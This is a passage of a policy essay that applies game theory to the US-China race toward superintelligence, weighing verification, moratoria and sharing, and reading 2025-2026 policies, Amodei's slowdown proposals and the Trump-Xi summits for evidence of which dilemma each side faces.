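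The choice between racing and pausing is also too crude. A state could slow down a little and do more testing, and Roussel and colleagues expect that a middle course would sometimes be best. Their "pause" is already a middle course, because someone still builds superintelligence and wins. At *W* = 1, a mutual pause gives each state an even chance of ruling or being ruled. Most governments would rather keep their independence than take that chance. If a real moratorium preserved that independence and was worth 0.75 to each state instead of 0.5, the lower threshold would fall from 2 to about 0.1. The model therefore probably understates how attractive a lasting moratorium would be.

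### Verification

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish verification, which lets countries check whether the others are keeping an agreement, from enforcement, which makes breaking it less attractive. In a trust dilemma, verification may be enough, since each country wants to hold back if it can be sure the others will too.

Detecting cheating can help in a prisoner's dilemma too. In the symmetric example with *W* and *C* both at 1, racing alone is worth 0.63, pausing together 0.5, and racing together 0.275. If a country that secretly starts racing has a 37 per cent chance of being found out in time for its rival to catch up, it can expect only about 0.5 from cheating. Any higher chance of detection makes keeping to the pause the better choice. The rival can deter cheating just by being ready to race too, without sanctions or bombing.

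Violations of an agreement not to race would be hard to detect in time. *Against racing to AGI* expects that developers will eventually be able to advance AI without big data centres, and inspectors who relied on counting chips would then miss a lot of development. Enforcement would also be difficult. The paper suggests severe economic sanctions as a starting point but finds few concrete proposals, and a country close to dominating the world might not care about sanctions.

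### Making second place less terrible

Governments can also try to lower *W*. The leader could promise to share the medicines, income and technology that superintelligence produced, so that the loser would still be much better off than before. In the symmetric example, a promise that halved *W* would lower both thresholds by more than half.

The loser would have to believe the promise, though, and a country about to become dominant has trouble making binding promises. Sharing is more convincing if it happens before anyone wins. AI 2040's *Plan A*, the roadmap Kokotajlo co-wrote, goes furthest in this direction. Besides delaying superintelligence until 2040, it would make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

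Spreading the technology would both lower *W* and increase the number of racers, and in Armstrong's model these changes nearly cancel out. When everyone's capability is public, two bitter rivals have a 42 per cent chance of disaster, while five rivals with half the enmity have a 45 per cent chance. Spreading the technology would therefore be dangerous unless something else kept the new competitors from hurrying. Plan A relies on a verified delay, backed by "mutually assured compute destruction".

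A country can also make losing less terrible without anyone else's agreement. It can protect its nuclear deterrent, harden its networks and avoid depending on a rival for chips or minerals. Frelinger and Mueller propose a similar strategy for the United States, which aims to avoid strategic disaster whatever happens rather than to win the race or slow it. A government that expects to survive second place has less reason to race. But if only one government feels safe, the other may race anyway and draw the first one in.

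### Acting without knowing which game it is

Nobody knows the real values of *W* and *C*, or how much danger haste adds. In September 2026, RAND published a strategy for this situation called Freedom of Action. According to Clark, RAND thinks the United States should spend money now to keep its options open until it knows more.

RAND describes seven options. The United States could seek dominance and suppress its rivals, or develop superintelligence jointly with a group of countries including China. It could prepare for advanced AI through voluntary commitments, staged deployment and incident reporting. It could pursue a verified worldwide moratorium, or stop its own frontier development and prevent anyone else's, by destroying foreign projects if necessary. It could trust markets and rapid iteration to make AI safe as development accelerates. If everything else failed, it could build isolated,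 self-sufficient settlements so that some people would survive and control their own lives.

The choice among them depends on RAND's five uncertainties, several of which resemble the variables in the games. Whether anyone can gain a decisive advantage relates to *W*, and how soon AI becomes too dangerous to be worth its benefits relates to *C* and the risk of racing. A third uncertainty, whether countries can cooperate to restrain AI, depends largely on verification.

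In the meantime, RAND wants the government to invest in safety research and in sharing the benefits of AI, and to learn to monitor frontier systems and computing power at home and abroad. It also wants technology for verifying possible agreements, security agencies adapted to AI, and emergency plans. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls for a global security architecture that would keep competing powers stable enough for people to learn to live with advanced AI.

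Much of this is useful in either game. Verification technology takes years to develop, so a government that waits to start until it wants a treaty will not have the technology ready. Monitoring computing power helps both a country that wants a moratorium and one that wants to know how far ahead it is.

But keeping every option open has a drawback in a trust dilemma. China will hold back only if it is confident that the United States won't race, and it can't be confident of that while Washington openly preserves the option of dominance. Thomas Schelling, who applied game theory to nuclear strategy, argued that a negotiator can sometimes gain by giving up choices. If the United States wanted mutual restraint, it might have to make racing harder for itself, in a way that China could see.

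## Whether the United States and China are acting on this fear

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress was to fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give the work its highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but the commission's report contained little evidence that the Chinese government had that goal.

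No such programme followed in the next year. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which his order compared to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose was to speed up science by training AI on the government's research data.

### What American policy aims at

In July 2025 the administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which said that whoever had the largest AI "ecosystem" would set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. This is a more modest prize than superintelligence. According to *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, the plan's measures include less regulation, more chip manufacturing, retraining for workers and support for open-source AI. Support for open-source AI is hard to reconcile with a fear of permanent second place, because anyone in China can download an open model,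 and a government that expected an intelligence explosion would want its companies to keep their model weights secret.

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X in August 2025 that forecasts of a rapid takeoff had been wrong, because none of the leading companies' models had pulled far ahead of the others. So one of the officials responsible for winning the race didn't believe that a small lead would become a large one.

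American chip sales also suggest a milder fear than the speeches. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a better AI chip than Chinese companies could make in quantity, in return for a quarter of the revenue. The H200 is still the most advanced chip that China can buy with a licence, according to Bessent in a Reuters report from November 2026 (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Supporters of these sales argue that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. That aim is sensible in a long commercial rivalry, but it would be strange for a government that believed nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

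But the United States may not need a Manhattan Project. The original cost about $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion in today's money. Amazon alone spent more than $100 billion on data centres, warehouses and other equipment in 2025. A president who wanted the United States to build superintelligence first could leave the work to such companies and remove obstacles for them, which is roughly what Trump has done. On the White House web page for the press release *ICYMI* (2026), the menu lists "Lead the World in SI" first among his priorities, above the economy and national security.

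### What China aims at

Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and most official Chinese documents support that judgement. In April 2025 Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI. The official account stressed self-reliance and said that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. That August the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan. Its targets are for more than 70 per cent of the relevant users to have AI agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The plan closely fits Jeffrey Ding's theory that power comes from spreading a technology widely.

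China published its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* three days after the American plan. In Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. China gave up little by saying this. A country in second place gains from rules that make the leader share its technology, so it would probably call for cooperation whether or not it was racing.

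Some official evidence suggests more ambition. In April 2023 the Politburo said China should attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and a month later the city of Beijing issued measures to promote it. The phrase is the usual Chinese translation of AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as an ordinary chatbot. At the 2025 study session Xi called for China to use its "new whole-nation system", the party's name for concentrating state resources on a strategic technology.

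Chinese companies are less ambiguous about their goals. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's cloud-computing conference that AGI was now certain but only a beginning, and that the final goal was artificial superintelligence that could improve itself and surpass people in every respect. He described three stages, in which AI first learns from people, then acts in the world to help them, and finally improves itself. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI and that its main obstacle was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

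Wu was speaking to customers, and Alibaba's shares jumped that day. He also promised to increase the company's existing plan to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. The existing plan averages less than $18 billion a year, under a fifth of what Amazon spent on its data centres and other equipment in 2025. It is substantial, but it doesn't resemble a national effort to reach superintelligence before the United States. American executives make similar speeches, and people don't usually take those as proof of what the US government wants.

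China's behaviour over chips is probably better evidence than anyone's speeches. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese customers had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chip industry. China seems to be accepting worse chips for a while to avoid depending on its rival, as a government would if it expected a long competition. If it expected the race to end in two years, it would buy every chip it could get.

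China may also be emphasizing applications because it is short of chips. A country that can't train the largest models has good reason to concentrate on using smaller ones. If Huawei's chips improve enough, Beijing might become interested in superintelligence. Present policy therefore shows that China isn't making an all-out attempt now, but it doesn't rule out a later one.

### How a mistaken belief can start a race

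Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence that China was racing to build superintelligence, and that Americans who kept saying it was could start such a race. He and the philosopher Stephen Cave had already warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it encourages people to cut corners and discourages cooperation.

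In a trust dilemma, a mistake about the rival's intentions is enough to start a race. With the payoffs in the earlier table (3 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone), a government can expect to do better by holding back if it thinks the chance of its rival racing is below 50 per cent. Suppose both governments put that chance at 30 per cent, so both hold back. Then a mistaken report leads American officials to raise their estimate to 60 per cent. The United States starts to race, China sees it and races too, and each ends up with 1 instead of 3. American intelligence will then find plenty of evidence that China is racing, which will make the mistaken report look correct.

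The real Manhattan Project began with a similar fear. Physicists who had fled Europe worried that Germany, where chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, would build a bomb first. The fear was reasonable, but by 1942 the German army had decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. The Allies found convincing proof of this only in November 1944, when an American mission captured scientists' papers in Strasbourg. By then the project employed more than 100,000 people. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left because there was no German bomb to compete with, and the rest carried on. After Hiroshima, Stalin ordered his scientists to build a bomb as quickly as possible.

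Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is weaker as a guide to what the United States should do now. Even if American rhetoric started the competition, Chinese companies are now trying to build AGI, and saying the race was a fiction won't stop them. But the argument gives American officials a reason to find out what Beijing is doing before they make public claims about it.

### Amodei's proposal

The events of autumn 2026 are an imperfect test of which of the two games better describes the United States and China. The games differ only in what a country does when it is confident that its rival is holding back, and neither government has ever been confident of that. The best available clue is whether a country offers to accept the same limits as its rival.

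The debate began on 8 September, according to *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Four days later Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted companies to keep training models but improve them more slowly, admit outside evaluators and use the extra time for safety. Altman and Musk responded favourably, and *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) lists leaders at Google as supporters of a coordinated slowdown.

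Among the companies, this looks like a trust dilemma. Amodei committed Anthropic to the evaluators regardless of what its competitors did, but made the slowdown itself depend on coordination. His competitors' support is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company that meant to keep racing would also welcome a promise from its rivals to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that kept every company in its place would therefore benefit Anthropic.

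Chinese critics had the same objection to Amodei's plan for countries. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wanted an eventual agreement with China, but also wanted Washington to stop selling the country powerful AI chips and chipmaking machines, and to keep Chinese companies from smuggling chips or renting them abroad. China would therefore stay behind during the pause he was offering.

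The standard games give the two countries equal positions, so a slowdown that preserves the American lead is closer to the earlier example in which a frontrunner has a 90 per cent chance of winning if both countries pause. If China thinks second place means subjection, it will accept that pause only if it thinks the gap between subjection and catastrophe is more than about four times the gap between victory and subjection. If the countries were equals, the threshold would be about two times. Preserving the American lead makes a slowdown safer for Americans but harder for China to accept.

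In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) agrees that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently second. He wants the United States to use the threat of holding back China's AI development to get a mutual deal. This would make chip controls more useful for diplomacy, since China could escape them by agreeing to slow down, an incentive it lacks if the controls stay in place whatever it does.

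### Two opposite criticisms

Many Americans thought Amodei was being too soft on China. Anthropic had itself written, in its scenarios for 2028, that democracies' main task was to avoid making it easier for China to catch up, and a slowdown could make it easier. Suppose China is seven months behind and both countries normally progress at the same speed. If American companies work at half speed for a year, they make six months' worth of progress while Chinese companies make twelve, so the lead shrinks from seven months to one.

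This assumes that Chinese developers do all their own research. If half their progress comes from copying American models, that half slows down too. They then make nine months of progress in the year, and the United States keeps a four-month lead. So people who complain most about Chinese copying should worry somewhat less about a slowdown.

Bauschard criticises Amodei from the other side, calling the claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He also asks how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants it to have. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War and quotes him telling CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China".

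Amodei doesn't need to prove that second place would be permanent to justify keeping chips from China. Senator Coons's fears about better weapons and more cyberattacks might be enough. But those fears justify giving up less than the threat of permanent second place would, and keeping chips from China could mean giving up its cooperation on safety. Bauschard is right that Amodei has to show how bad a Chinese lead would be before anyone can say whether preventing it is worth what the United States would give up.

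### The replies from Trump and Beijing

Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's essay appeared. The Associated Press reported that he said whoever wins AI wins and conceded that "we can put guardrails", but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". He also said that all the United States needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

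Of that autumn's events, this one best fits a prisoner's dilemma. A government that believes the prize is enormous and doesn't believe in the catastrophe does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Trump didn't offer to slow down if China did, and he refused because the United States was ahead. If he meant it, Chinese restraint would only have made racing more attractive to him. But his chip sales suggest he may not have meant all of it.

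China's commerce ministry replied on the Monday, calling Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan found the remarks in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the newspaper that Amodei admitted he would need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. The phrase "Cold War script" comes from Stan's headline, and The Decoder had already found "Cold War logic" in an essay Amodei published in June.

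The ministry's reply fits neither game, because in both the only choice is whether to hold back, and the ministry was objecting to the terms. It might have refused equal terms too, but nobody had offered them. The reply also shows how mistaken beliefs spread. The ministry treated Amodei's essay as evidence of what "the US" was doing, much as Americans treat Alibaba's speeches as evidence about Beijing. But Amodei runs a company and had no authority to speak for the United States, whose president had just rejected the slower half of his plan. Liu Shaoshan, another researcher quoted by the *Global Times*, gave a reason for treating companies this way. He said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

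### The Washington summit and the Accord

Less than two weeks later Xi visited Washington for three days. The two governments agreed to meet by November for a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what either side would have to report. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts told CBS there had been no breakthrough but that the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

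Neither government agreed to slow down, so the summit doesn't show which game they were playing. An incident channel is useful in either game, even if both governments intended to race as fast as they could. After the attack on Hugging Face that summer, it was easy to imagine American agents breaking into a Chinese company by accident and Beijing taking it for an attack. A phone call might keep such a mistake from becoming a crisis.

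Talking may not be enough to keep two countries in a trust dilemma from racing, even though each wants to hold back if the other will. The game theorist Robert Aumann explained why in 1990. In the payoffs given earlier, if China has decided to race, it gets 2 when the United States holds back and only 1 when the United States races. China therefore wants the United States to hold back whatever China itself plans to do, and it would promise restraint either way, so American officials can learn nothing from the promise. A dialogue can help to end a race if it leads to inspections, but the two governments announced no inspections.

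On 29 September, three days after Xi went home, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The audits are to be independent, but the Accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

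The Accord would be an adequate response to the race between companies only in a trust dilemma. Independent audits could reassure each company that the others were being careful, which is all a company that already wanted to be careful would need. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would gain by cutting corners even if its rivals' audits found no problems, and a voluntary accord wouldn't punish it. In either case, the Accord doesn't affect the race with China much, because it lets everyone press ahead.

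### Shenzhen

On 16 November, the United States announced its rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad. The rule took effect three days later, the day Trump met Xi again, in Shenzhen. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC afterwards that he and Xi thought it was "good to have at least minimum guardrails" on superintelligence, but that "we didn't get into the definition".

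Reports from the larger news organisations only partly support the idea of an agreement on guardrails. The account by Xinhua, China's state news agency, doesn't mention guardrails (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). It says Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, while Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence". The Reuters report in AsiaOne is more definite. It says Bessent told reporters the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

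Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement in Lima in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement covers much more but is harder to check. A foreign inspector can't easily tell whether an officer considered an AI's recommendation or followed it without thinking.

Bessent was right to say that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". Neither side wants a machine to start a war by mistake, and each benefits from keeping its own officers in charge even if the other doesn't. The two sides therefore face neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a trust dilemma, as long as human control doesn't make an army too slow. If it does, each side will be tempted to remove the human, and they will face a dilemma.

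Trump had not changed his position on the race itself. He said that day that he opposed strong regulations meant to control and suppress superintelligence, adding, "Frankly, I won't allow that." EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call for coordination. But Xi did not say what China would give up, and a country that is behind has more to gain from a pause, so the contrast does not establish that China was in a trust dilemma and the United States in a prisoner's dilemma.

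Bessent's argument for staying ahead had become milder by November. In September he had said there was no day after tomorrow if China won. In November he said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also thought China was probably many years behind in chips. If he is right, the United States has more room to slow down than his September speech implied. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts doubt the friendlier mood will survive the new chip rules. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

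### Amodei's second essay

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the United States pass a law based on five principles. It would require companies to assess risks, have their models tested and audited, and let evaluators work inside the company. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors by itself, and pace the development of frontier models more generally. He praised the White House for setting up the incident channel and said the Accord had encouraged steps like his own.

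A law would deal with the race between American companies whichever game they are in, because a company that cheated would face penalties as well as suspicion. Amodei still wants to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He calls pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". So he is still a frontrunner who will slow down only as far as the lead allows, and China has the same reason to object as it had in September.

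Even so, his law would come closer than anything else that autumn to Schelling's recommendation that a country make it harder for itself to race and let its rival see that it has done so. The law would impose a speed limit on American companies before China had agreed to anything. Chinese officials could read the law, but to know whether companies were obeying it, they would have to rely on evaluators they had no part in choosing. If companies could remove confidential evidence from the evaluators' reports, as Anthropic did from METR's assessment, the reports could be missing the most important evidence.
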